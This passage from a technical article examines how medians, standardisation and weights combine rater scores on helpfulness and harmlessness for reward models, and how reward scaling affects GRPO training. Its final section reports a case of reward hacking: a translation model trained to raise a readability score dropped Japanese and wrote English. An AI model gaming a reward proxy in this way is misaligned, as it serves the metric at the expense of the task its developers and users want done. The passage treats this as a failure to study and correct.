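The Tukey median also takes longer to compute. The coordinatewise median requires little more than one pass through the scores on each criterion. With n raters and k criteria, the best general method for finding a deepest Tukey point takes time proportional to n log n when k is two and nᵏ⁻¹ when k is three or more. For 100 raters and ten criteria, which produce only 1,000 scores, that is on the order of 10¹⁸ steps. Faster methods find a point that is fairly deep but not the deepest. For five raters and two criteria, the computing time is negligible even over millions of responses.

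Two other medians ignore units for similar reasons. The Oja median does so because an affine map multiplies the areas of all the triangles that a point forms with pairs of raters by the same factor. The simplicial median, which Regina Liu proposed in 1990, is the point that lies in the most triangles with raters at their corners. An affine map turns triangles into triangles and keeps the same points inside them. With three raters, the areas in Oja's definition have the same total for every point in the raters' triangle, and the simplicial median has only that one triangle to count. All points in the triangle therefore tie under both definitions, and their centre of gravity is again the mean.

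## Does standardising the scores first solve the problem?

A developer can remove the geometric median's dependence on units by first dividing the scores on each criterion by a measure of their spread across raters. The developer then takes the geometric median of the divided scores and multiplies each coordinate of the result by that criterion's spread.

Multiplying every helpfulness score by 10 also multiplies the spread by 10. The scores divided by the spread stay the same, so their median does too. Multiplying the median's helpfulness value by the new spread then gives ten times the old combined helpfulness. This holds for any measure of spread that grows in proportion to the scores.

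In the earlier panel, five raters scored a response (1, 8), (3, 8), (5, 0), (7, 8) and (9, 8). Moving helpfulness to a 100-point scale lowered the geometric median's harmlessness score from 7.3 to 1.0. If the developer first divides each criterion's scores by their standard deviation, the harmlessness score is 7.2 on either scale.

### The choice of spread measure

Dividing each criterion's scores by their spread amounts to setting the unit factor s to the harmlessness spread divided by the helpfulness spread. The scores then determine s, but only after someone has chosen how to measure spread.

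The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation. A common robust alternative is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which Chen and Cherapanamjeri define as the median distance of the scores from their median. Response A's helpfulness scores of 1, 5 and 9 lie 4, 0 and 4 points from their median, so their MAD is 4. Its harmlessness scores of 8, 2 and 6 lie 2, 4 and 0 points from their median, so their MAD is 2.

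| Divide by | Helpfulness spread | Harmlessness spread | s | Geometric median | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | | | 1 | (5.37, 4.55) | 9.92 |
| standard deviation | 4 | 3.06 | 0.76 | (5.67, 5.05) | 10.73 |
| range | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | (5.70, 5.08) | 10.78 |
| MAD | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | (6.46, 5.58) | 12.04 |

The rival, with its total of 10, wins on raw scores but loses under all three measures. A rival with a total of 11 would beat response A if the developer divided by the standard deviation, but lose to it if the developer divided by the MAD. If the developer divided by the largest distance from the median, which is 4 on both criteria, the original rival would still win.

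Raters 4 and 5 give response A (7, 9) and (2, 3). With them added, even the comparison with the original rival depends on whether the scores are divided by the standard deviation or the MAD. Both MADs are 3, so dividing by them leaves the total at its raw value of 9.97, and the rival wins. The standard deviations are 3.35 and 3.05. Dividing by them brings the total to 10.08, and response A wins.

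One reason to prefer the MAD to the standard deviation is that it is more robust. Suppose rater 3 in the three-rater example reports a helpfulness of 900 instead of 9. The raw geometric median becomes rater 2's vector, (5, 2), and dividing by the MADs first gives a combined helpfulness of 6.5. Dividing by the standard deviations gives 286, close to the mean's 302. The false score raises the standard deviation of helpfulness to 518, so after division rater 3 is only about two units from each of the other raters, roughly as far as they are from each other. Rater 3 therefore keeps about a third of the weight, and multiplying by 518 at the end makes the error nearly as large as the mean's.

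Standardising by the MAD also fails when more than half of the raters give exactly the same score, because the MAD is then zero and a developer can't divide by it. This happens on harmlessness in the panel above, where four of the five raters agree, and it will happen often on a five-point rating form.

### Mixed criteria

Standardising each criterion separately does not stop the result from changing when the criteria are mixed. If the developer replaces response A's scores with their sums (9, 7 and 15) and differences (−7, 3 and 3), the standard deviations are 4.16 and 5.77. Dividing by these, taking the geometric median and converting back gives (4.88, 4.84), for a total of 9.72. The rival now wins, whereas response A won with 10.73 when the developer standardised helpfulness and harmlessness. The developer cannot divide by the MAD instead, because two of the three differences are equal,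 which makes their MAD zero.

Without standardising, the geometric median gives 9.92 for both versions of the criteria. So standardising makes the rule equivariant under rescaling but no longer under rotation. By Tyler's theorem, the mean is the only rule with both properties when there are three raters.

Grübel's orthomedian averages the coordinatewise median over all rotations. This makes it equivariant under rotation, but it loses the coordinatewise median's equivariance under separate rescaling of the criteria. For response A, the orthomedian is (5.37, 4.72), with a total of 10.09. If the developer halves the helpfulness scores first, it becomes (6, 5.5) in the original units and the total rises to 11.5. The coordinatewise median is (5, 6) in the original units with or without the halving.

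### Whitening the whole panel

To handle mixtures as well, the developer has to standardise the criteria jointly, using a scatter matrix to describe how they vary together. A scatter matrix is a symmetric matrix S, computed from the panel's scores, that becomes BSBᵀ when every score vector x becomes Bx + b. The covariance matrix is a familiar example. For response A, its diagonal entries are the variances, 16 and 9.33, and both off-diagonal entries are the covariance, −4.

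Möttönen, Oja and colleagues (2023), in *The Asymptotic Properties of the One-Sample Spatial Rank Methods*, give the procedure in four steps:

1. Compute a scatter matrix S from the score vectors.
2. Multiply every score vector by S^(−1/2), the inverse of the matrix square root of S. This is called whitening, and it gives the panel the same spread in every direction.
3. Take the geometric median of the whitened vectors.
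4. Multiply the result by S^(1/2) to return to the original criteria.

Suppose someone mixes the criteria with an invertible matrix B before the first step. The new whitened vectors are then the old ones multiplied by

O = (BSBᵀ)^(−1/2) B S^(1/2)

Multiplying O by its transpose gives the identity matrix, so O is a rotation. Whitening therefore reduces every affine map to a rotation. The geometric median rotates with the panel, and the last step undoes the rotation.

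Serfling (2011), in *Invariance and Equivariance*, points out that the square root of a scatter matrix is not unique, because rotating one square root gives another. Any of them will do for the geometric median, but the coordinatewise median changes under rotation, so it needs a transformation that leaves no choice of rotation.

Chakraborty and Chaudhuri (1996), in *On a transformation and re-transformation technique*, standardise the scores in a way that handles both rescaling and mixing, by taking the axes from the data. With k criteria, the developer picks k + 1 raters, treats one as the origin, and uses the differences between that rater's vector and the other k as axes. The developer then expresses the scores in these coordinates, takes the coordinatewise median, and converts it back. An affine map moves the axes together with the scores, so every rater's coordinates stay the same. Chakraborty,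 Chaudhuri and Oja later applied the technique to the geometric median in *Operating transformation retransformation on spatial median and angle test*, and found that it improves accuracy most when the criteria are correlated or have different scales.

Someone still has to pick the k + 1 raters. According to Serfling, Chakraborty and Chaudhuri look for the set whose axes, after whitening, are closest to perpendicular and equal in length. With n raters, checking every set takes on the order of nᵏ⁺¹ steps. For 100 raters and ten criteria, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ possible sets of eleven.

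### Three raters again

With three raters and two criteria, whitening the scores by their own covariance matrix turns any triangle of raters into an equilateral one. Let zᵢ be rater i's whitened deviation from the mean, scaled so that the products zᵢzᵢᵀ add up to the identity matrix. Sen, Jurečková and Picek (2015), in *Affine equivariant rank-weighted L-estimation of multivariate location*, recall that the squared lengths of these deviations add up to the number of criteria, which is 2. With three raters, each squared length must be 2/3.

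To see why, write the three deviations as the rows of a table with two columns. The columns are perpendicular, have length 1, and each add up to zero. Now add a third column with 1/√3 in every row. All three columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and in a square table the same must then be true of the rows. Therefore

‖zᵢ‖² + 1/3 = 1 and zᵢ·zⱼ + 1/3 = 0

The three raters are equally far from the mean, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them is (−1/3)/(2/3) = −1/2, so they are 120 degrees apart and form an equilateral triangle. The geometric median of an equilateral triangle is its centre, so converting back to the original scale gives the mean of the three score vectors, (5, 5.33), with a total of 10.33. Whitening before taking the orthomedian gives the same point.

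Chakraborty and Chaudhuri's axes do no better with three raters. In these coordinates the raters' vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), whatever triangle the original vectors form. Their coordinatewise median is (0, 0), the vector of whichever rater the developer chose as the origin.

Serfling gives an example of the same problem from hypothesis testing. A statistician has two observations on two variables and wants to test whether the second observation comes from a more widely spread distribution than the first. If the test has to give the same answer after every invertible linear map, it must ignore the data, because such maps can turn almost any pair of observations into any other. Without that requirement, a useful test exists. Affine maps can likewise turn any triangle of raters into any other, so a fully equivariant rule can't respond to the triangle's shape, even when two raters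 nearly agree and the third is far away. Serfling says he neither endorses nor rejects requirements like these.

### Choosing the centre and the scatter together

For larger panels, whitening gives a real median, but whitening with the covariance matrix doesn't protect against bad raters. Dhar and Chaudhuri, in *On Statistical Efficiency of Robust Estimators of Multivariate Location*, discuss a version proposed by Isogai that uses this matrix. They note that its breakdown point is 0% because the covariance matrix's is also 0%. The matrix fails in the same way the standard deviation did with the score of 900.

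A more robust choice is the scatter matrix that Tyler (1987), in *A Distribution-Free M-Estimator of Multivariate Scatter*, introduced. It uses only the directions of the raters' vectors from a centre and ignores their distances. This creates a circular problem, since the developer needs a centre to compute the matrix and the matrix to compute the centre. Hettmansperger and Randles (2002), in *A practical affine equivariant multivariate median*, solve for both at once. With eᵢ = S^(−1/2)(xᵢ − m) for rater i's whitened deviation from the centre m, and uᵢ = eᵢ/‖eᵢ‖ for its direction, they require that

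(1/n) Σ uᵢ = 0 and (1/n) Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ = (1/k) I

where I is the identity matrix. The first equation is the balance of unit pulls that defines the geometric median, applied to the whitened scores. The second makes the pulls equally strong along every axis. *Robust signal dimension estimation via SURE* (2022) notes that the equations determine S only up to an overall factor, which makes no difference to the resulting median.

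Nordhausen and Sirkia (2023), in *HR.Mest*, document a program for the statistical language R that finds the solution by repetition:

1. Start with the coordinatewise median as the centre, and compute Tyler's matrix around it.
2. Whiten the scores with this matrix, take their geometric median, and convert it back to get a new centre.
3. Compute Tyler's matrix around the new centre, and return to step 2 until the centre moves by less than a millionth of a point.

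They warn that nobody has proved that the procedure converges.

With five raters and two criteria, the equations hold only if the five whitened directions are exactly 72 degrees apart. (If we write the directions as complex numbers, the equations make them the five roots of z⁵ = c for some constant c.) For response A this happens at (4.88, 5.23). The candidates for the five-rater panel now look like this:

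| Preparation before the geometric median | Result | Total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, or division by the MADs | (4.74, 5.23) | 9.97 | rival |
| division by the standard deviations | (4.78, 5.30) | 10.08 | A |
| whitening by the covariance matrix | (4.85, 5.28) | 10.13 | A |
| Hettmansperger-Randles | (4.88, 5.23) | 10.11 | A |

Changing the units or mixing the criteria changes neither of the last two results, but they differ from each other. If a rival were close enough, the winner would depend on the choice of scatter matrix.

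With three raters, the equations have too many solutions. The first equation holds only when the three directions are 120 degrees apart, and the second then holds automatically. For any point inside the triangle, some linear map spaces the three directions from it evenly, so every interior point is a solution. The program therefore returns its starting point, which for response A is the coordinatewise median, (5, 6), with a total of 11. If new instructions add half a point of helpfulness for each point of harmlessness, the program returns the new coordinatewise median, which converts back to (3, 6), with a total of 9. On a panel this small, the answer depends on how the developer entered the criteria, even though the program's documentation calls the median affine equivariant.

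Another method standardises in every direction at once. The Stahel-Donoho estimator, which Chen and Cherapanamjeri describe, measures how far a point lies from the median of the scores in each direction, divides by the MAD in that direction, and chooses the point whose largest value is smallest. This method also fails with three raters whose scores form a triangle. In the direction perpendicular to any side, two raters have the same score, so the MAD is zero and every point off that side's line has an infinite value. No point lies on all three lines, so every point's largest value is infinite and the estimator cannot choose between them.

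### What larger panels gain

With enough raters, joint standardisation keeps most of the resistance to bad raters. Chakraborty and Chaudhuri prove in *A Note on Robustness of Multivariate Median* that, for n raters and k criteria, a suitable choice of axes can give a breakdown point as high as (n − k + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n. With two criteria, this means that corrupting the result takes two bad raters out of five or four out of nine, compared with three and five for the ordinary geometric median. The gap widens with more criteria. With 21 raters and ten criteria, six bad raters are enough, compared with eleven for the geometric median.

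Dhar and Chaudhuri also compare how much information each rule extracts from the raters. They measure this by efficiency, the variance of the mean divided by the variance of the rule. At 78.5% efficiency, a rule needs 1,000 raters to match the accuracy of a mean over 785. For large panels with normally distributed scores, they report:

| Rule (all affine equivariant) | 2 criteria | 10 criteria |
|---|---|---|
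| Geometric median after transformation | 78.5% | 95.1% |
| Coordinatewise median after transformation | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| Minimum covariance determinant | 15.3% | 32.7% |

In simulations with only ten observations on two variables, the transformed coordinatewise median was still about 75% as efficient as the transformed geometric median. All of this assumes that the raters' scores scatter symmetrically around one true score. When raters disagree about what counts as harmful, it is unclear what the true score would be.

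Panels with many criteria and few raters remain difficult. *High-Dimensional Hettmansperger-Randles Estimator and its Applications* (2025) explains that the usual algorithm stops working in high dimensions because a matrix it must invert becomes singular. A 2016 extension keeps only the diagonal of the scatter matrix, which is a robust form of dividing each criterion by its own spread and again gives up equivariance under mixing.

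### Spread is not importance

Even where standardising works mathematically, it sets the units by a rule that has little to do with what they should be. When a developer divides by standard deviations, one standard deviation of helpfulness counts for as much as one of harmlessness. In the three-rater example, a point of disagreement about harmlessness then counts as much as 1.31 points about helpfulness, and this figure falls to 1.10 after raters 4 and 5 join. With the MAD, it falls from 2 to 1. The relative weight of the two criteria in the distance therefore depends on who is on the panel, even though the response is the same and nobody has changed their mind about what matters.

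The rule also magnifies small disagreements. Suppose three raters give a response helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (1, 8.0), (5, 7.9) and (9, 8.1). They nearly agree on harmlessness, and the raw geometric median is (5, 7.9). After division by the standard deviations, 4 and 0.1, a tenth of a point of harmlessness matters as much as four points of helpfulness, and the median becomes (4.15, 7.98). If raters 1 and 3 swap their harmlessness scores, the combined helpfulness rises to 5.85 and the response's total rises from 12.13 to 13.82, even though the differences in harmlessness are probably noise.

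Serious disagreement has the reverse effect. If some raters notice a danger that others miss, the harmlessness scores spread out and each point of harmlessness counts for less in the distance, when a developer might well want it to count for more. Raters can also differ widely on a criterion because its instructions are vague, or agree on it because it hardly matters for the prompt. Neither the spread of the scores nor a scatter matrix is enough to tell these cases apart.

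Standardising the scores removes accidental differences in scale, such as those caused by switching to a 100-point form or training a reward model for longer. But it would be a neutral default for developers with no view about the exchange rate only if there were a reason to prefer one measure of spread to another, and two reasonable measures give different winners for the five-rater panel.

### Pooling the scales over responses

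In the running example, all three raters give the rival (6, 4), so its spread is zero on both criteria and the scores can't be divided by it. The developer can skip the division for a unanimous response, since any sensible median returns the shared vector. Near-unanimous responses are harder to handle because dividing by a small spread magnifies small differences, as the scores of 7.9 to 8.1 showed. Adding a small constant to each spread prevents extreme magnification, but the constant is in points of the criterion, so 0.1 means something different on a 100-point form and the result again depends on the units.

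A better remedy is to compute one spread per criterion over many responses and use it for all of them. Every response then goes through the same rule, and unanimity on one of them does no damage. If a developer converts the whole collection of scores to new units, the pooled spreads change in proportion, so the geometric median remains equivariant under rescaling. (Training methods that standardise rewards across sampled responses do something related, but usually after the raters' scores have been combined.)

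The choice of measure of spread matters just as much when the scores are pooled. Suppose the pool contains the scores of response A and the rival, six on each criterion. With the pooled standard deviations, s = 0.80 and response A wins with a total of 10.60. The pooled MADs are 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, so s = 2 and response A loses with a total of 7.34. When the developer computed the MADs from response A alone, s was 0.5 and response A's total was 12.04.

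A real pool would need far more than two responses. A larger pool would be more stable, but the ranking of two responses would still depend on which others are in it. For example, adding many bland answers that everyone rates as harmless shrinks the spread of harmlessness scores, so each point of harmlessness counts for more. A developer can at least fix the pool in advance and publish it, as Fang and colleagues did in a similar situation when they calibrated their scores on 512 separate prompts. The distance then uses the same exchange rate between criteria for every panel, and others can see how that rate was set.

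## Do the final weights bring the units back?

The final weights make the result depend on the units again if a developer changes the units without adjusting the weights. The choice of scale can determine the winner both in the rule that combines the raters' scores and in the weighted sum that follows. A median that handles rescaling well fixes the problem only in the first step.

A weight is a number of reward points per point of a criterion, so it has units too. If the developer multiplies every helpfulness score by s, each new point is worth 1/s of an old one, and the developer has to divide the helpfulness weight by s to keep the same reward:

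(w₁/s) × (s × helpfulness) = w₁ × helpfulness

The helpfulness weight divided by the harmlessness weight is the exchange rate, the number of harmlessness points that offset one point of helpfulness. In the three-rater example, the weights are equal, so the rate is 1. If the developer triples the helpfulness scores and keeps the weights equal, one original point of helpfulness offsets three points of harmlessness, even though nobody has decided that helpfulness matters more.

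Rescaling one criterion can reverse the ranking. Response A's coordinatewise median is (5, 6) and the rival's is (6, 4), so A wins 11 to 10 when the coordinates are added. Tripling the helpfulness scores changes the medians to (15, 6) and (18, 4), and the rival wins 22 to 21. The table lists response A's reward first.

| Rule | Original units | Helpfulness tripled, same weights | Helpfulness tripled, its weight divided by 3 |
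|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinatewise median | 11 to 10 | 21 to 22 | 11 to 10 |
| Tukey median | 10.33 to 10 | 20.33 to 22 | 10.33 to 10 |
| Geometric median | 9.92 to 10 | 17 to 22 | 7 to 10 |

Correcting the weight restores the first two results exactly. It can't restore the third, because the geometric median itself depends on the units. Halving the helpfulness scores instead of tripling them would make response A win, even with the weight corrected.

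With the coordinatewise median, response A trails the rival by one point of helpfulness and leads by two points of harmlessness, so it wins at any exchange rate below 2. With the Tukey median, its lead on harmlessness is only 1.33 points, so it wins only at rates below 1.33. A developer with an exchange rate of 1.5 would get different winners from the two rules, even though both handle units correctly.

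### How to convert the weights

Many developers make the weights add up to one. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5, once adjusted for the tripled helpfulness scores, then become 0.25 for helpfulness and 0.75 for harmlessness. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change any ranking, but it can change training, since larger rewards count for more against a fixed penalty for drifting from the starting model. When Takakura and colleagues compare different weights, they avoid this by fixing the amount of drift instead of the size of the penalty.

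We can also convert the weights when the criteria are mixed. Suppose new instructions add half a point of helpfulness for each point of harmlessness. The weights should change from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5), because the new helpfulness score already includes half the credit for harmlessness. In general, if the scores change from x to Ax + b, the weights w become (Aᵀ)⁻¹w. This preserves the ranking under any rule that is equivariant under the change, so it works for the Tukey median but not for the coordinatewise median.

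No single change to the weight can make up for a nonlinear change of scale, such as from probability to log-odds. A weight of 1 on a safety classifier's probability corresponds to a weight of about 0.25 on the log-odds when the probability is between 0.50 and 0.60, but only about 0.004 when it is between 0.990 and 0.999. The developer has to convert the median from log-odds back to a probability before applying the weight.

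### What equal weights can mean

Even equal weights set a trade-off between rewards, and that trade-off depends on how the developer scaled the scores. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) tests a variant of its method that rescales each reward by its range, which the developer has to know in advance. With equal weights after this rescaling, the full range of one reward counts as much as the full range of the other. If helpfulness runs from −10 to 10 and harmlessness from 0 to 5, one point of harmlessness counts as much as four points of helpfulness.

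Fang and colleagues apply one common scale to both calibrated scores, which doesn't change how much a point of one score counts relative to a point of the other. *Two is better than one* divides each reward by its own spread before giving both a weight of 0.5, so how much a point of one reward counts relative to a point of the other changes when the spreads change.

Scoring every criterion from 0 to 1 doesn't make their units comparable either. In one experiment, *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* gives equal weights to harmlessness, conciseness and a stand-in for helpfulness. The harmlessness score is 1 minus a toxicity classifier's probability, and the helpfulness score is the number of words divided by 120, capped at 1. Leaving conciseness aside, twelve more words in a short answer offset a 0.10 rise in the probability of toxicity, a trade-off that probably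 no one would choose deliberately.

The harmlessness score in that experiment averaged 0.999 before training began, so it had little room to improve and could hardly affect which responses won. This was because of the responses rather than the weights. A developer who raised the harmlessness weight to give harmlessness more influence would also change how the reward treats the rare toxic answer.

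### Weighting first or aggregating first

So far the developer has combined the raters first and applied the weights afterwards. The developer could instead apply the weights first, to get a total for each rater, and then take the median of the totals. For response A, the median of the totals 9, 7 and 15 is 9, while the total of the separate medians is 11. Using means instead of medians gives 10.33 in either order.

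The rival's total is 10, so response A loses if the developer weights first and wins if the developer takes the coordinatewise median first. If the harmlessness weight is 1 and the helpfulness weight is the exchange rate e, A wins with weighting first when e is below 0.8, and with the median first when e is below 2. When e is between 0.8 and 2, the result depends on the order of the two steps.

Taking the median before or after weighting sometimes gives the same result. As with splitting a criterion, this happens when the raters' scores put them in the same order on both criteria. *Use of the median in Physics and Astronomy* (2008) proves that the median of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the medians when the quantities are independent and each has a symmetric distribution. If raters' errors meet these conditions, the two results should nearly agree on a large panel.

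When disagreement is lopsided, the sum of the criterion medians can differ from the median of the raters' totals. Suppose a response contains two dangers, each scored under a separate criterion, and each rater has a 40% chance of noticing each danger, independently of the other. A rater scores a criterion 0 if they notice its danger and 10 if they don't. Among 100 raters, about 36 notice neither danger, 48 notice one and 16 notice both. On each criterion, 60 raters give a 10, so the medians add up to 20, the maximum. But 64 raters noticed at least one danger, and the median of the totals is 10.

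### Why only the mean avoids the choice

A better median can't remove this conflict. Let h and m be the lists of the raters' helpfulness and harmlessness scores, let (T₁, T₂) be the combined vector, and let t(u) be the result of applying the rule to a single list u. If the order of the steps never matters, then for all weights

w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ = t(w₁h + w₂m)

Setting the weights to (1, 0) and (0, 1) shows that T₁ = t(h) and T₂ = t(m). Setting them to (1, 1) then gives

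t(h + m) = t(h) + t(m)

Setting the weights to (c, 0) also shows that multiplying a list by c multiplies its result by c. The rule t must therefore be a sum of the raters' scores with fixed coefficients. The coefficients are equal if t treats all raters alike, and they add up to one if t returns the shared score when all raters agree. Under both conditions, t is the mean. The ordinary median is not additive, since in the three-rater example t(h) + t(m) is 11 and t(h + m) is 9.

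Dudley gives a closely related theorem that only the mean is equivariant under singular maps as well as invertible ones. A weighted sum reduces two criteria to one, so it acts like the singular map from (h, m) to (w₁h + w₂m, 0). The Tukey median is equivariant under every invertible map but not under this one, so response A gets 10.33 if the developer aggregates first and 9 if the developer weights first. The mean gives the same score in either order, but one bad rater can still move it arbitrarily far.

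The same restriction applies to measures of spread. *On characterizations of the covariance matrix* (2018) shows that, under some regularity conditions, the covariance matrix is the only scatter matrix that is equivariant even under singular maps. For response A, the entries of the covariance matrix give the variance of the raters' totals as 16 + 9.33 − 2 × 4 = 17.33, which matches the variance calculated directly from the totals 9, 7 and 15. Robust scatter matrices don't generally have this property, so a developer who wants a robust measure of disagreement about the reward should calculate the totals first.

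The developer can make the orders agree for one chosen set of weights by returning the whole score vector of the rater whose total is in the middle. For response A, this is rater 1's vector, (1, 8). But the combined vector then depends on the weights. At an exchange rate of 2, the raters' totals are 10, 12 and 24, and the combined vector becomes rater 2's (5, 2).

### The case for weighting first

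If the developer combines each rater's scores into a weighted total before taking the median, the weights are the only decision about scale. When the criteria are rescaled or mixed, converting the weights to match keeps every rater's total the same, and so the median too. This doesn't contradict Tyler's theorem, because the weights supply information that the scores don't contain. The developer also no longer has to choose between the coordinatewise, geometric and Tukey medians, since all three are the ordinary median when there is only one number per rater.

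The median total also respects unanimity. If every rater's total is higher for one response, its median total is higher too. In the earlier pair of responses, where all three vector medians went against every rater's preference, the response that the raters prefer has a median total of 11, against 10 for the other. A majority preference doesn't guarantee a higher median. If three raters' totals are 3, 5 and 10 for one response and 2, 7 and 9 for the other, two of the three prefer the first, but the second has the higher median.

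Economists face a similar choice when they measure poverty across several attributes, such as income and health. In *On Measuring Deprivation and the Standard of Living in a Multidimensional Framework*, Dutta, Pattanaik and Xu (2003) say the conceptually sound procedure is to measure each person's overall deprivation first. They show that going attribute by attribute is guaranteed to give the same result only under "extremely stringent conditions". In *On measuring deprivation and living standards of societies in a multi-attribute framework*, Pattanaik, Reddy and Xu (2012) call the attribute-by-attribute approach seriously flawed, because no version of it can treat individuals symmetrically and satisfy two other appealing conditions.

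Combining each attribute separately discards the record of which scores belong to the same person. We can keep response A's helpfulness scores of 1, 5 and 9 fixed and reassign the harmlessness scores among the raters in six ways. The coordinatewise medians add up to 11 in all six cases, but the median of the raters' totals ranges from 7 to 13. In a study of poverty, the same loss can hide whether two hardships fall on one person or on two.

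How far this argument applies to raters depends on what their scores represent. If a score expresses what a person wants, that person's total is meaningful, which makes a good case for weighting first. If the scores are error-prone measurements of a response's qualities, it may not matter that two particular errors came from the same rater.

### The case for aggregating first

Totals don't exist when each reward model scores only one criterion. A developer might have three reward models for helpfulness and three others for harmlessness, with no basis for matching a model in one group to a model in the other. Pairing them arbitrarily could give response A any of the median totals in the six panels above. The coordinatewise median needs no pairing because it takes the median of each criterion separately. Dutta and colleagues note that poverty researchers with only aggregate data are often forced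 to do the same.

Taking the coordinatewise median before applying the weights also protects better against raters who get single criteria wrong. In the earlier example, where ten raters each make one large error, this order gives the correct total of 50, whereas weighting first gives 1,000.

Another reason is that the weights may change. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers objectives whose weights vary across contexts or over time, and compares a model trained with one set of weights to an idealised design that picks the best response once the objective is known. A combined vector lets a developer apply new weights later and check harmlessness against a minimum. This advantage is modest if the developer has kept the individual scores, because recalculating the median of the totals takes little computation, but it is larger if only the combined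 result was kept.

### What a complete specification includes

"Median across raters, equal weights" isn't enough to determine whether response A beats the rival. A developer also needs to give

- the unit of each criterion, including the rating form or reward model and any calibration;
- the weights in those units;
- the rule for combining raters, including how it breaks ties and, for the geometric median, the units in which it measures distance;
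- whether the weights come before or after that rule.

The geometric median needs a scale for distance as well as weights for the reward. A developer could use the same exchange rate between criteria for both, so that a disagreement worth one reward point has the same length on either criterion. A change of units would then not affect the result, provided the developer converts the weights too. The distance scale is still a separate choice, because how much harmlessness should offset a point of helpfulness doesn't determine how strongly disagreements about each should affect the median.

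Fang and colleagues describe their calibration alongside their weights, which covers most of the first two items. Converting those weights to raw model scores would also require the calibration statistics.

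## What has reward scaling done in training experiments?

When developers add rewards with unequal scales, training mainly improves the reward that varies most. In one experiment, a language model that was supposed to learn readable Japanese translation wrote in English instead. Several researchers have tried standardising each reward before adding them, with mostly good results but some clear failures.

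None of these experiments takes a median. Each reward usually comes from a single model or rule, so there are no scores from different raters to combine. The experiments test the weighted sum, so they can't show whether one median is better than another. They are still relevant to a developer who takes a median across raters, because the developer then has to add the resulting scores in a weighted sum too.

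### How group-relative training works

Most of the experiments build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that the DeepSeekMath project introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the language model writes a group of G responses. Response g receives a total reward S_g, which GRPO converts into an advantage:

A_g = (S_g − mean of the group's totals) / (standard deviation of the group's totals)

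Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If four responses to one prompt have totals of 10, 11, 13 and 14, their advantages are −1.10, −0.55, 0.55 and 1.10. These advantages are scaled by the spread across responses to the prompt, whereas standardising before a geometric median uses the spread across raters of one response.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the overall size of the reward irrelevant. If a developer doubles both weights, the totals and their standard deviation double too, and the advantages stay the same. But GRPO divides only after the developer has added the rewards, so their relative scales still affect the advantages.

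### Why the reward that varies most dominates

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. Their first theorem gives this correlation for reward i as

(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ·σᵢ)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. The proof is short. Subtracting a mean and dividing by a positive number don't affect a correlation, so the advantage can be replaced by the total. The covariance of reward i with the total is its own variance plus its covariances with the other rewards, and dividing by the two standard deviations gives the formula.

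Their illustration uses two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total has a standard deviation of √(1 + 25) = 5.10, so the rewards' correlations with the total are 1/5.10 = 0.20 and 5/5.10 = 0.98. Two criteria that varied equally would end up like this if a developer moved one from a 10-point scale to a 50-point scale.

*MO-GRPO* standardises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. Each of K uncorrelated rewards then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 for two. As with standardising across raters, the units of each reward no longer affect the result.

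The difference is larger when the rewards conflict. For standard deviations of 1 and 5, the theorem gives these correlations with the advantage:

| Correlation between the two rewards | Smaller reward, added first | Larger reward, added first | Either reward, standardised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| −0.3 | −0.10 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

In the last row, the advantage is negatively correlated with the smaller reward. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* proves that, for small training steps, a reward rises or falls according to the sign of its covariance with the combined score, averaged over prompts. A mild conflict between the rewards can therefore make the smaller one fall during training, even though it has a positive weight. Standardising each reward separately prevents this for two rewards unless they are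 exact opposites. With three or more, a reward that conflicts with several others can still be negatively correlated with the advantage.

Ichihara and colleagues first tested their method on a simple problem in which a network chooses among 50 options and receives three noisy rewards. The noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second reward also had a tenth of the first subtracted from it. GRPO learned the two less variable rewards slowly or not at all, while standardising each reward separately produced a better policy faster. On average, all three rewards rank the options in the same order. The experiment therefore shows that a noisy reward can hinder learning from more precise ones, but not how to trade off rewards that favour different options on average.

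### Readable translations in the wrong language

In experiments closer to practice, Ichihara and colleagues trained three small language models to translate from English into Japanese. They used data from the 2021 to 2023 editions of a translation competition for training and the 2024 edition for testing. One reward was BLEURT, a neural network's score for translation accuracy. The other was jReadability, which measures how easy a Japanese text is to read. The jReadability scores varied more across responses. As an independent check, GPT-4o-mini compared the translations with those of the untrained model, considering both accuracy and readability.

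Llama-3.2-3B had the most dramatic results. The table includes Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation.

| Training | Accuracy score | Readability | Sum of the two | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.40 | 42.6% |
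| Each reward standardised first | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |

The model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability and still got 0.57 for accuracy. The other two models did better with GRPO, winning 66.0% and 53.0% of comparisons, but standardising the rewards separately raised these figures to 76.8% and 88.8%.

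GRPO's objective was to increase the sum of the two raw scores, and it achieved a higher sum than separate standardisation for all three models. The mistake was in the objective, which gave a point of readability the same weight as a point of accuracy.

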